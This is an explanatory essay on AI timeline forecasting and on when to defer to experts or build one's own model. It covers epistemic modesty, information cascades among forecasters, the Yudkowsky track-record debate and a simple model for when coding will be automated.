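# AI timelines: deferring to other people's forecasts or building your own model

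## What does it mean to defer on AI timelines, and why might it be rational?

An AI timeline is a person's probability distribution over when AI will reach a stated level of capability. People often report only the median, the date by which they think AI is as likely as not to have reached that level. The level is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive tasks, but forecasters use different thresholds, so a date means little without a definition of what is being forecast. Many people plan careers, research or grants around advanced AI, and most cannot study timelines for long. Since about 2020, writers on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two websites that host much of the debate about AI risk, have argued over whether such people should adopt the forecasts of those who have studied the question or make their own.

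Suppose Ruth, a biology graduate, is deciding whether to start a five-year PhD in AI safety. If AI that can do most research arrives in her third year, she would have done better to take a job now. She reads for a few weekends and settles on a median wait of 25 years for AI that could do 99% of today's fully remote jobs. That estimate is her independent impression, meaning what she believes from the arguments and evidence she has examined herself. Many people in the debate call this an "inside view". She then learns that several people who have spent hundreds of hours on the question expect this AI much sooner, and she cuts her median to 15 years. The 15-year estimate is her all-things-considered view. The ten-year change is deference, because she gave weight to other people's judgement based on who they are, apart from the reasons they offer. If one of them had instead convinced her with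 an argument she had missed, her independent impression would have changed and she would not have been deferring.

### Three experts, several answers

Ruth can't solve her problem just by deferring to the experts, because they disagree. *AI Timelines*, a three-hour written dialogue from 2023, compares expert forecasts for this milestone. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, had a median of 4 years, Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy had 13, and Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch had 40.

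The arithmetic mean of those numbers is 19 years. The geometric mean, which treats doubling and halving as equal steps, is about 12.8, and the median is 13. Ruth could use any of these and say she was deferring to the experts.

She could also leave the medians alone and mix the three whole distributions. For each date $t$ she averages the chance each forecaster gives to arrival by then:

$$F(t) = \tfrac{1}{3}\left[F_{\text{Kokotajlo}}(t) + F_{\text{Cotra}}(t) + F_{\text{Erdil}}(t)\right]$$

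The mixture can differ a lot from a forecast centred on the average of the medians. Suppose, for illustration, that each forecaster's uncertainty is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with about a two-thirds chance that the true wait is within a factor of 2.7 of the median. Then the chance of arrival within Ruth's five-year PhD is about 59% on Kokotajlo's curve, 17% on Cotra's and 2% on Erdil's. The mixture gives 26%, while a single curve of the same shape centred on the 19-year mean gives 9%. The mixture's median is close to 13 years, but its middle 80% runs from about 2 years to 76. The late end of that range is roughly 36 times the early end, compared with about 13 times for each individual curve.

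The right method depends on why the experts differ. Averaging medians makes sense if each expert's forecast is a noisy estimate of the same quantity. Mixing makes more sense if one expert has roughly the right model and Ruth can't tell which, and the 2023 dialogue seems closer to that case. Cotra and Kokotajlo both started from a model that estimates how much computing power AGI needs and when someone will have it. Erdil told Cotra and colleagues that he gave even odds that such a model would capture most of what mattered, and that if he trusted it fully, he would probably agree with Cotra on remote jobs. Much of the gap between 13 years and 40 therefore came from how much each of them trusted a line of argument. Erdil said he saw no reason to trust his own reasoning as much as the other two seemed to trust theirs. Ruth hoped to leave the question of self-trust to the experts, but their forecasts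 already depend on how much each expert trusts their own reasoning.

These forecasts are from 2023 and have since changed. FutureSearch (2026), which tracks researchers' published medians, found that everyone who updated their median between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

### Lewis: your own view gets no bonus

Epistemic modesty is the view that you should give your own opinion no more weight than that of anyone equally well placed to judge. *In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) argues for a strong form of this view.

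Adam and Beatrice are peers, equal in everything that affects their accuracy. They argue about whether a tree is an oak until each knows all of the other's reasons. Adam still puts the chance at 80% and Beatrice at 40%. Oliver knows that the two are peers but nothing about the tree. He should say 60%, because he has no reason to favour either of them, and over ten thousand such trees he would make smaller errors by splitting the difference than by leaning towards one of them. Adam and Beatrice also know they are peers, so Lewis concludes that they should say 60% too.

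Adam has looked at the leaves and Oliver hasn't, which is the obvious objection to Adam moving toward Oliver's estimate. Lewis answers that Adam's 80% already takes the leaves into account. If Adam moves to 60% and then raises his estimate again because the leaves still look convincing to him, he counts them twice.

The case for averaging gets stronger with more peers, because the expected error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of independent guesses. Ten guessers cut it to about a third, and a hundred cut it to a tenth. When the other person is a better judge than you, the right compromise is closer to their view than to yours, and sometimes it is to adopt their view entirely. Lewis compares a layperson's opinion to a sundial and an expert's to an atomic clock, since the sundial adds nothing once you have read the clock.

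As a working rule, Lewis suggests identifying the plausible experts on a question and believing what they converge on, or having little confidence in any answer if they don't converge. He still wants people to think for themselves, since somebody has to find new evidence. He recommends keeping two estimates, one "by my lights" and one "all things considered", and publishing the first so that others can combine it with theirs, but acting on the second.

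Straight averaging can fail when people hold different evidence, because the best combined view can lie outside the range of their opinions. Lewis concedes this, using an example from the computer scientist Hal Finney. Someone flips two coins, then shows one to you and the other to a friend. Both are heads. You each report a 50% chance that both coins are heads, so the average is 50%. But either of you would have reported zero after seeing tails, so the two reports together prove that both are heads. Adam and Beatrice avoid this problem only because they had already told each other everything.

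### Yudkowsky: use everything you know, including about yourself

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI safety researcher who founded LessWrong, argued against modesty in his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*, mainly on the grounds that modest reasoners ignore evidence. Probability theory requires you to condition on everything you know, including facts about your own reasoning, such as what you have studied, how your past predictions turned out, and which errors you have trained yourself to avoid. In Yudkowsky's description, the modest reasoner instead places himself in a broad group, such as "people who think their judgement is above average", and assumes he is as reliable as its average member.

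Yudkowsky uses sleep as a counterexample. People spend about a third of their lives asleep, and dreamers mostly don't realise they are dreaming. Someone who conditioned only on "I seem to be awake" would have to put the chance of being asleep right now at around 33%. Nobody reading this should do that, because a waking person has far more to go on, and shouldn't give up that reasoning just because a dreamer would misuse it.

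A second argument is that most people believe in God, so someone who gave every mind equal weight would have to move a long way towards theism. When Yudkowsky put this to a defender of modesty, the man replied "just no". Yudkowsky says the man was then trusting his own reasoning about when to trust his own reasoning, which modesty forbids. Lewis's partial answer is to put the probability of theism at 10%. He discounts the majority because believers don't form their views independently, and he gives more weight to better-informed groups, who tend to be atheists. That number is defensible, but reaching it took a good deal of personal judgement, and Lewis admits that weighing expert groups in this way starts to resemble the inside view he set out to avoid.

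Yudkowsky does defer to people. He once spent two months writing a lesson on sunk costs that his colleague Anna Salamon thought they should improvise and test. When the lesson flopped, he concluded that he was no better than Salamon at judging which of them was thinking more clearly, and he became slow to disagree with her once she had heard his reasons. He deferred to her because of that result, not because of majority opinion or credentials, and his outward credentials were stronger than hers.

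### What each would have Ruth do

The dispute makes little difference to Ruth, because her estimate of 25 years should count for little on either view. Lewis would say she is nowhere near a peer of people who have spent hundreds of hours on the question. Yudkowsky would have her condition on everything she knows about herself, including that she has read about it for a few weekends. Their views differ on someone who has done several months of serious work and disagrees with the field, and in that case AI timelines are awkward for both views.

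Lewis's argument depends on identifying a class of experts, and people disagree about who belongs to it. He raises this problem himself with the example of someone in the early 1940s asking whether there would soon be explosives many orders of magnitude more powerful than existing ones. Explosives experts would have said no and the physicists of the Manhattan Project yes, so the choice of whom to defer to depended on whether the question was really about explosives or about physics. For AGI, the relevant experts could be machine-learning researchers, staff at AI companies, economists or professional forecasters, and these groups give different dates. Even people close to the technology differ widely. Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, predicted powerful AI by early 2027, while a post from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, put the chance of that at about 6%.

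The answer also depends on when Ruth asks. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) describes how expert opinion drifted towards later dates during 2025 and then reversed within months. In October 2025, the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as a decade from working, and two months later he described them as a powerful alien tool. Wiblin thinks the main debates between optimists and sceptics about near-term AGI are still open because nobody has the evidence to settle them. A modest reasoner who deferred throughout that period would have shifted their timelines back and forth along with everyone else.

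Yudkowsky's method has a different weakness when applied to AI timelines, because it depends on feedback. He learned to defer to Salamon from a test whose result came back after two months. AGI will arrive only once, and by then it will be too late to use the lesson for planning. Smaller questions do resolve sooner. Cotra made forecasts about AI software engineering in January 2026, and by March, in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she already considered them much too conservative. But a miss on coding benchmarks is only limited evidence about the date of AGI. With so little feedback, it is easy to explain away whoever disagrees with you. You can say that company heads talk up short timelines to raise money, or that academics prefer long ones because they fear looking foolish. In *Living in an Inadequate World*, a chapter of the same book, Yudkowsky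 warned careless reasoners, "You will detect inadequacy every time you go looking for it". Lewis asks anyone who debunks the experts, "How are you better?", and spotting a bias in someone else doesn't answer that question.

One compromise in Lewis's essay suits AI timelines better than his main rule. You work out for yourself how the considerations fit together, and defer to others on how much weight to give each one. His example is early opinion on space travel. Astronomers and rocket scientists agreed on the acceleration a spacecraft would need, but only the rocket scientists knew whether anyone could produce it. Someone who understood how the question broke down would have known whom to ask about each part.

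Forecasters already do something like this. Kokotajlo works with the AI Futures Project, whose model takes as one input how fast AI's boost to programmers' speed is growing. In the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), survey data from Anthropic suggested that the boost was doubling about every three and a half months. Kokotajlo used a doubling time of five months, partly because two researchers he respects thought the growth was slower. He deferred on that number but kept his own structure for the model. Ruth could do the same with a much cruder model, as long as she can say which parts are her own.

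### Ord: if they disagree, spread out

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, argued in 2026 that people should respond to lasting expert disagreement by holding "broad timelines", a distribution wide enough to include most of what serious forecasters believe. Someone with a narrow range has to assume that well-informed people outside it see the matter less clearly, and when peers disagree, that assumption is wrong about half the time. The forecasters' own distributions are also wide. The three from the 2023 dialogue overlap a good deal despite their different medians, and Ord thinks simply mixing them would be a reasonable approach.

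Ord's median forecast for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years away. He loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He kept to those figures in an interview summarised in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), and listed dismissing dissenting experts as a common mistake.

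This is close to Lewis's rule for experts who don't converge, and it is hard to fault as a starting point for someone in Ruth's position. But while disagreement is a reason to use a wide distribution, it doesn't determine where the middle should be. Erdil told Cotra and colleagues in 2023 that no distribution over arrival dates is simply "more uncertain", because you still have to pick a typical timescale, and he picked a long one. Ord's 2038 likewise rests on his own views about AI, such as his doubt that computing power can keep growing at its recent pace. Some of the spread may be spurious, because people forecast different things under the same name, which Ord also counts as a common mistake.

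In a comment on Ord's essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agreed with its apparent thesis that timelines should be broad, but held that most people should still focus on short ones. He argued that if AI comes soon, fewer people will have worked on the problem, the risk will be higher, and plans will be easier to target because less of the world will have changed. Work aimed at an early arrival also tends to be more useful if AI comes late than work aimed at a late arrival would be if AI comes early. He gave perhaps a 50% chance of AI fully automating AI research within five years. That figure was closer to his independent impression, which he usually states in public so that people don't defer to a view he partly took from others. Taking account of other people's views made his distribution a bit wider and its median somewhat later, but he didn't think it made much difference.

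Ord accepts that work aimed at short timelines has special advantages, but he recommends a portfolio in which some people work on each plausible timeline. He thinks someone with a rare chance to build an institution or a field over a decade shouldn't drop it because transformative AI might come first. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a project that needs five years to produce results loses about a fifth of its expected value, which is a small loss if the project is several times better than the alternatives.

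The forecast Ruth uses affects how much good one option must do, relative to another, to be the better choice. Suppose she must choose between work that is useful only if AI arrives within five years and a PhD that is useful only if it doesn't. At Ord's one in five, the work is the better choice only if it would do more than four times as much good if AI arrives by then as the PhD would if it doesn't. At even odds, it would only have to do more good than the PhD. Greenblatt's 50% is for a different milestone from Ord's, so Ruth can't compare the two figures directly, and neither measures how much good her PhD would do.

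## Whom do people defer to, and what can go wrong?

In October 2022 the researcher Sam Clarke asked users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on AI timelines. Anyone could respond, and 91 people did. The two most common answers in *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke and McCaffary, 2023) were Ajeya Cotra and the respondent's own independent impression, each at least twice as common as any of the remaining answers. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy came next, clearly ahead of everyone else. A weighted count, with three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third, gave similar results.

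Clarke and McCaffary put Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano in one cluster because their views depend on similar assumptions and arguments, so a respondent who named all three wasn't relying on three independent opinions. Clarke also suspected that some of the people named less often were deferring to those named more often. Cotra later wrote that she now deferred heavily on timelines to Ryan Greenblatt and to engineers at Redwood Research and METR (a group that tests what AI systems can do), so her forecast wasn't independent of theirs. She said they understood the arguments she cared about most and had much more hands-on experience with frontier AI.

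Clarke had expected more people to name surveys of machine-learning researchers and Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts. He was glad they hadn't, partly because many of the surveyed researchers seem to hold inconsistent views. Staff at Epoch chose differently when they rated published forecasts. Sevilla reported in *Literature review of TAI timelines* (2023) that they gave their highest rating for a judgement-based forecast to Samotsvety, a team of forecasters, although they found Cotra's the most compelling of the inside-view models. A reader of the review wished it were easier to tell how independent these sources were, since Metaculus users had presumably considered the other forecasts.

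Clarke lists three limits of his survey. The volunteers probably don't represent forum users, let alone everyone who makes decisions based on timelines. He didn't ask how much weight people gave to each name. And respondents may have drawn the line between deferring and thinking for themselves in different places, which matters a lot because "myself" was one of the two top answers. One forum user thought they might well have answered "inside view" when they really had intuitions picked up from the people around them. The user also thought Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates had shaped those intuitions more than they deserved to. Nobody seems to have repeated the survey, so its ranking only describes 2022.

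### Ten reports, one source

Clarke ran the survey because of a worry he set out in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (Clarke, 2022). Many people state a timeline, but he suspected that few have worked one out themselves. Listeners may then treat every stated timeline as an independent impression when all of them come from "the same (e.g.) ten people". This is an information cascade, in which people adopt a view because others hold it, and many reports rest on little evidence.

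Suppose Ruth starts with odds of 1 to 4, a 20% chance, that AI able to do nearly all remote jobs will arrive within ten years. Ten acquaintances tell her they expect it by then. She thinks each of them is twice as likely to say so if it's true as if it's false, so each independent report should double her odds. If $k$ independent sources lie behind what she hears, then

$$\text{odds} = \tfrac{1}{4} \times 2^{k}$$

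Ten independent reports take her to 256 to 1, or about 99.6%. But if all ten acquaintances got their view from the same blog post, she has heard one report ten times, and her odds should only rise to 1 to 2, which is 33%. With three sources behind the ten reports, the answer is 67%. The conversations might sound identical in all three cases. (A copied view can be worth something extra if the person compared several forecasters before picking one, but it isn't worth another doubling.)

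Lewis's argument for averaging has the same weak point, because the error of an average only shrinks quickly if the guesses are independent. If $n$ equally accurate forecasters make errors that have a correlation of $\rho$ with each other, averaging them is as good as averaging

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, ten forecasters are worth 1.8 independent forecasters and a hundred are worth just under 2. *Why should I have opinions about AI timelines*, a newcomer's essay from March 2026, reaches the same conclusion about prediction markets and community forecasts after the writer had half-jokingly considered rolling a die to choose which forecaster to believe.

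A commenter on Clarke's post recalled hearing from more than a dozen people in 2018 that AI would soon pass a certain threshold. Asked why, they said that smart people they trusted were saying so. A couple of those smart people said they had heard it from other smart people and from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. The cascade spread a belief that proved correct about a year later, but the agreement of a dozen people was hardly better evidence for it than Hassabis's word alone.

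Clarke mainly fears that people hold their timelines too firmly because they think they have more evidence than they do, and that the community will come to believe it has the question "pretty worked out". He also expects groups of friends to converge on a date for no good reason. He admits this could be useful, since somebody should be doing serious work on each plausible timeline.

### Saying whom you defer to

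Clarke recommends that people say whom they are deferring to and how, and ask others how they arrived at their numbers. In his examples, one person says they defer to Cotra because she seems to have thought about it most. Another says they spent 30 minutes putting their own numbers into her model and got a median of 2030, but don't know whether they accept its assumptions. If Ruth's ten acquaintances talked like this, she could count the sources behind their forecasts.

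Greenblatt tries to reduce the problem as a speaker by usually stating something close to his independent impression in public. He admitted in his comment on Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026) that he can't fully separate that impression from deference, because his views come from talking to a wide range of people. The practice also works only if listeners know about it. Someone who mistook his forecast for his all-things-considered view would think he had already allowed for the people who disagree with him.

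Another commenter on Clarke's post pointed out that when someone gives you technical reasons for expecting AI in a certain number of years, you may believe you are responding to the reasons when you are really deferring to the person. The reasons you hear are also selected. The speaker may not know or mention the best counterarguments, and you may have sought out that speaker because of their views.

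*The problem of graceful deference* (Benson-Tilsen, 2025) applies Clarke's remedy to Yudkowsky. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen considers Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker on the risk from AGI but thinks deferring to him went badly, because so many people made the same mistakes at once. His answer was, "We just have to say that we're deferring." Wei Dai, a longtime LessWrong contributor, objected that some of Yudkowsky's strategic choices had looked wrong to him at the time, and that people planning a career in the field could have studied those questions for themselves. Dai has a point, because openness about deference would tell Ruth how many opinions she has heard but would not correct a mistake in the original opinion.

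### Has groupthink made timelines shorter?

The direct evidence is mostly people's memories, and they conflict. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, recalled around 2020 that a few years earlier many people in his part of the effective altruism movement had thought short timelines more likely than not. Some had wondered whether new students should start machine-learning PhDs, since AGI might arrive before they graduated. The mood then faded without much new evidence for longer timelines, and Garfinkel thought too much deference was part of the problem. A researcher from the same circles replied that this mostly didn't match their experience, but they did remember people getting worked up over news that "people at OpenAI had short timelines", though nobody was clear about which people, or how short their timelines were.

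There is better evidence that early dates spread more widely than late ones. In 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. By then, according to a commenter on Ord's essay, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031. One of the authors explained that 2027 had been Kokotajlo's median when they started writing, and that changing a nearly finished draft would have been a lot of work. They thought 2027 was plausible and didn't explicitly choose it to attract attention. Even so, a reader who remembered only the title was left with a date earlier than either man's median.

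Published work may underrepresent researchers with short timelines. Those who expect AGI within two years may feel they can't stand around writing papers, as Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center put it in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Their conclusions can then spread by conversation while their arguments stay hard to check. The people who volunteer forecasts aren't a random sample either. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group in which half expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and 90% expected them by 2040. A commenter on Clarke's post also warned of "anti-deference", where a community distrusts a critic, such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, so much that his doubts about deep learning make its members expect AGI sooner.

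Kokotajlo has argued that cascades instead push people toward longer timelines. He once polled readers, and the timelines they gave as independent impressions were noticeably shorter than those they gave as all-things-considered views. He called this weak evidence, and added that people who expected AGI within 15 years often kept quiet, either because they would sound crazy or because they thought their reasons were dangerous to share. The person he was arguing with worried that this silence left short timelines with almost no solid public defence. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* felt uneasy about giving their real probabilities in a 2020 survey of researchers, in case their answers made the community look weird. Short timelines were less respectable then than they are now, so these accounts don't rule out pressure in the opposite direction since.

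People can also agree because they have seen the same evidence. The forecasters who moved their dates earlier in the first months of 2026 had all watched the same AI systems improve. The economist Philip Trammell has proposed telling the difference by looking at how a group came to hold an unusual belief. If its members started with ordinary views and changed their minds after looking into the question, an outsider should move some of the way towards them. If they held the belief from the beginning, an outsider should lean back towards what everyone else thinks.

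The AI safety community includes some people who changed their minds, which counts in its favour on this test, and others who joined because they already expected AGI soon, which doesn't. Karnofsky, for example, was publicly fairly dismissive of AI risk before he changed his mind and wrote up why, though his change was about risk more than dates. The community is also less uniform than it can look from outside. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) interviewed 17 experts about how human-level AI might play out and found more opposition to the standard views than expected.

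### Garfinkel on Yudkowsky's record

If many opinions come from a few people, the reliability of those people matters a great deal. In June 2022 Garfinkel examined one of them, Yudkowsky, who had just written an essay saying that humanity was almost certain to die from misaligned AI. Garfinkel thought the essay was frightening people mainly because of who had written it. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) argues that people shouldn't defer to Yudkowsky more than to anyone else who is smart and has spent a lot of time on AI risk.

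Most of the post is about risk, but one of its examples is a timeline. In 2001 Yudkowsky expected his small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, most likely in about 2008 or 2010 and by 2020 at the latest, but the team didn't. In 1999 he had guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and he thought it would probably wipe out humanity by default. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers in a basement making AGI from a handful of insights and not much computing power. Garfinkel reads these as signs that Yudkowsky tends to make dramatic predictions with too much confidence.

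He called the examples "cherry-picked" in the post itself and said a fuller survey would surely make Yudkowsky look better. After a long argument in the comments, he conceded that his main claim lacked support, because he had given reasons to trust Yudkowsky less but had barely weighed them against Yudkowsky's long experience and early insights. He also conceded that he should have explained where the examples came from. He had read a lot of old papers and mailing lists a few years earlier, and he used the cases that came to mind first. After commenters offered a more favourable reading of one example, about how AI systems' preferences would fit together, he considered dropping it.

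Garfinkel didn't retract the rest. Some people had compared the nanotechnology forecast to a silly high-school essay, and he answered that few teenagers start an organisation and spend years working on such a belief. He also argued that being the first to take an idea seriously doesn't make someone the best judge of how likely it is. For example, the first person to take the lab-leak theory of COVID-19 seriously may not be the most reliable judge of whether it's true.

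The 2001 forecast was clearly wrong, and anyone thinking of adopting Yudkowsky's dates should know about it. But it is only one forecast, made when he was in his early twenties, and Garfinkel didn't check the track records of Cotra, Christiano or anyone else in the same way. Without that comparison, the error is a reason to discount Yudkowsky's confidence, but it doesn't show that someone else's forecasts deserve more weight.

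### Ngo: defer to worldviews

The AI researcher Richard Ngo thought Garfinkel was measuring the wrong thing. He argued that people who open up a new field will make bad predictions along the way, so "a mixed track record is the price of entry". Cautious researchers may have clean records only because they never made a big claim. Ngo thinks deference is mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and that originality matters more for this than calibration (how well someone's stated probabilities match how often they turn out to be right). He also warned that if the community rewards calibration, it will reward people who report all-things-considered views, and soon everyone will be deferring to people who are deferring to others.

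Garfinkel replied that whether someone is unusually innovative is a separate question from whether you should adopt their probabilities. This reply is strong for timelines, because Ruth has already decided to take AGI seriously and still needs a decent estimate of the chance that it arrives during her PhD.

Ngo's answer was that the exact amount of deference often matters little. Suppose an organisation's work is valuable only if Yudkowsky is right about a few key claims. Yudkowsky is 90% sure of them, and Ngo and all other safety researchers are 10% sure. If you treat Yudkowsky as just another researcher, you use roughly 0.1. Alternatively, you could assume he is twice as confident as he should be, which cuts his 90% to 45%, and give that corrected view 30% of the weight:

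$$0.3 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.205$$

The organisation now looks about twice as valuable. Ngo said a factor of two should rarely change a grant decision in a field as uncertain as AI safety.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, offered biosecurity as a counterexample. Work to prevent human extinction from a pandemic only matters if AI doesn't kill everyone first. Someone who puts AI doom at 99.99%, a figure Shah had heard attributed to Yudkowsky, should cut their estimate of that work's value by a factor of 10,000, while someone at 50% should only halve it. So whom you defer to can change your estimate of a grant's value by a factor of 5,000. Other commenters guessed that Yudkowsky's real figure was nearer 95%, which would still leave a tenfold gap.

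Both calculations are right, but they apply to different kinds of deference. Shah's gap appears when you adopt one person's view completely. If you give the 99.99% view 30% of the weight and the 50% view the rest, the chance that the biosecurity work matters falls from 50% to about 35%, so the work loses less than a third of its value. Shah thought Ngo's way of averaging was a bad method for comparing projects, because it would almost never rate one project far better than a critic believed it to be. Ngo objected that Shah had borrowed a single number from Yudkowsky and ignored the rest of his outlook. Yudkowsky also thinks most work on AI safety is unlikely to succeed, so in his view moving money from biosecurity to AI would achieve less than the 99.99% suggests.

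This is why Ngo wants people to defer to whole worldviews. You work out what each worldview implies you should do, then look for a compromise that follows each one on the decisions that matter most under it. Shah accepted this as a reasonable model but said the weights still matter, since cutting a worldview's share from 50% to 30% moves a fifth of your resources. A grant-maker can split a budget that way, but Ruth, who can't split a PhD, could instead base her next two years on the short-timelines worldview and later choices on the others.

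Ngo has also illustrated the danger of deferring one number at a time. Suppose you think your plan has a 90% chance of earning $1,000, while experts think it has a 10% chance of earning $100. If you trust both views equally and average the chances and the payoffs separately, you get a 50% chance of $550, worth $275. But the plan is worth $900 on your view and $10 on theirs, which average $455. Ngo took this as a reason to avoid all-things-considered probabilities when making decisions. Trammell disagreed, because ordinary probability can handle a chance of success that depends on how much success would be worth. Trammell is right about that, since giving each complete view a 50% chance of being correct also yields $455. The mistake is to average the parts separately, which is easy to do with timelines. Greenblatt thinks AI is more dangerous if it comes early. If Ruth took her dates from him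 and her estimate of the danger from someone who expects AI in 2060, she would be planning for a future that neither of them predicts.

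## Why build a model of your own, and what does it take?

Ruth could avoid combining one person's dates with the dangers another person predicts by working out a single picture of how AI will develop, even a crude one. People who advise against this often cite research suggesting that forecasters do better when they take the "outside view" and put less trust in whatever story they find convincing. That sounds like a reason for Ruth to drop her own reasoning and adopt the forecast from an expert survey.

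Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, argued that this goes beyond what the research supports. The outside view originally meant reference-class forecasting, in which you ignore a project's details and predict how long it will take from how long similar projects took. Kokotajlo thought the evidence from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments supported that practice. Two years earlier, he had summarized that evidence and urged people to use the outside view far more. But by 2021 he had heard people apply the label to extrapolating trends, correcting for their own biases, distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction, and deferring to experts. He guessed that only a fifth of uses involved a reference class. People called deferring to a large group an outside view and deferring to a few trusted people an inside view, and they used both labels for Cotra's timelines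 model.

Kokotajlo worried that people trust other methods called "outside views" because reference classes, which share the name, have a good reputation. For example, someone might say that the AI safety community attracts people with short timelines, so "on the outside view" they will move their own date five years later. But they chose the five years by intuition and never checked for biases in the other direction. Kokotajlo also objected when someone told him that outside views are the only option for AGI because nobody has seen it arrive before. He thought this was backwards, because the method works best when there are many past cases to count.

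Garfinkel disagreed in the comments. He hadn't found the confusion much of a problem, and he thought most of the items belonged together. Deferring to experts, for example, treats "claims that experts in this field make" as a reference class and assumes most of its members are true. He also read Tetlock's work as showing that people who forecast complex social events from their own causal stories often do very badly. An outside view doesn't have to be very reliable to improve on that, and people who give up a poor one may replace it with something worse.

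Garfinkel and Kokotajlo were closer on timelines than this suggests. Garfinkel said that if someone took their dates from a survey of AI researchers and defended them by saying that outside views beat inside views, the conversation would probably be horrible. He thought people should instead discuss when it makes sense to defer heavily to experts and whether this is such a case, and Kokotajlo wanted the same discussion. A later reviewer of Kokotajlo's post thought a permanent ban on the phrase "outside view" went too far and suggested asking people what they mean by it. Kokotajlo called that sensible but stood by the ban. Either way, Ruth can't use a tournament result about reference classes to decide whether to adopt Cotra's date.

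### What a borrowed number leaves out

Suppose Ruth adopts someone else's median of 15 years and then reads that AI progress at a leading company has doubled in speed. She can't tell from the number whether to move to 14 years or to 5, because she doesn't know which facts it depended on. A September 2022 forum post on the dangers of deferring made this argument, and added that people often adopt what they only guess others believe. If Ruth's supervisor turns down a long project, for example, she might conclude that he expects AGI soon, when he just thought the project was dull.

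She could wait for her source to publish a new number, which is a reasonable way to handle news if the source updates often. But waiting is less useful for deciding what to do. If a biologist knows only when AI is forecast to be able to do nearly all remote jobs, she can't tell whether people will still be doing laboratory work years after AI takes over programming. For that she needs some account of which tasks AI will take over first, and why.

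A detailed forecast can also be checked early, because it gives you much more to compare with events than a median date alone. Kokotajlo writes down a concrete path for the next few years, waits, compares it with events, and then speeds up or slows down the rest of the path. In August 2026 he judged that the world was moving at about 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project uses the term Automated Coder for the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. That milestone would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*, and in early 2028 at 60%.

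Ruth can do all this without checking everything herself. In *Some thoughts on deference and inside-view models* (2020), the AI safety researcher Shlegeris borrowed an idea from Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. A mathematician using Lean can type "sorry" in place of a step, and the program will accept that step for now and check the others. Shlegeris wanted people to know where their own beliefs rest on unchecked steps like these. "I believe this because Nick Bostrom says so" is an acceptable step, as long as you know it's there and what would change your mind about it.

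Shlegeris learned this from his own case. He became convinced early on that AI safety research was useful, and only later noticed how much his argument assumed. For instance, it assumed that no other drastic technology would come first and that researchers could make progress before knowing what AGI would look like. Ten years later he still thought the conclusion was right, but he had mistaken a sketch of an argument for a proof. He worried that newer members of student effective altruism groups were less sceptical than his friends had been in 2015, and that people who only defer never learn to think for themselves. He also didn't want someone who works in operations to feel inadequate because their model of the world is worse than a full-time researcher's.

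The newcomer who half-jokingly considered rolling a die to choose a forecaster reached a similar conclusion in 2026. At first they thought there was no point in trying, because Kokotajlo and Cotra were smarter and had spent thousands more hours on the question. Then they noticed that nobody was asking them to ignore every existing forecast and learn machine learning from scratch. Comparing experts' credentials had felt rigorous and humble, but it had let them avoid learning anything about AI. They decided they needed to study the arguments, and that this wouldn't take very long.

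Some people think newcomers should spend less time on timelines. The forum post *Enough about AI timelines we already know what we need to* argues that talk of timelines frightens people who want to get involved and seldom helps them act. It suggests that if each new AI model changes your strategy, you should probably pick one that depends less on dates. That is good advice for anyone who has such an option. But one reply pointed out that timing determines whether the current US administration will make the most important decisions about AI, which matters a lot to anyone choosing a political strategy. It is also hard to make a plan for a five-year PhD robust to different timelines.

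### A model with three inputs

The August 2026 forecast from the AI Futures Project includes a model small enough for Ruth to run on paper. It starts from the coding speed-up, $u$, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at AI companies. A value of 1 means that AI doesn't help at all, so $u-1$ measures what AI adds. The model assumes that this quantity keeps doubling at a fixed rate. If the speed-up is $u_0$ today, $u-1$ doubles every $d$ months, and Automated Coder needs a speed-up of $u_{AC}$, then the wait in months is

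$$T = d \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{u_{AC}-1}{u_0-1}\right)$$

Kokotajlo's median inputs were a speed-up of 2x today, a doubling time of 5 months, and a speed-up of 20x for Automated Coder. AI's contribution therefore has to grow 19-fold, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026, that gives May 2028. The first row below uses his inputs, and each other row changes one input.

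| Speed-up now | Doubling time | Speed-up needed | Wait | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | 15 months | November 2027 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 25 months | September 2028 |
| 4x | 5 months | 20x | 13 months | September 2027 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 20x | 33 months | May 2029 |

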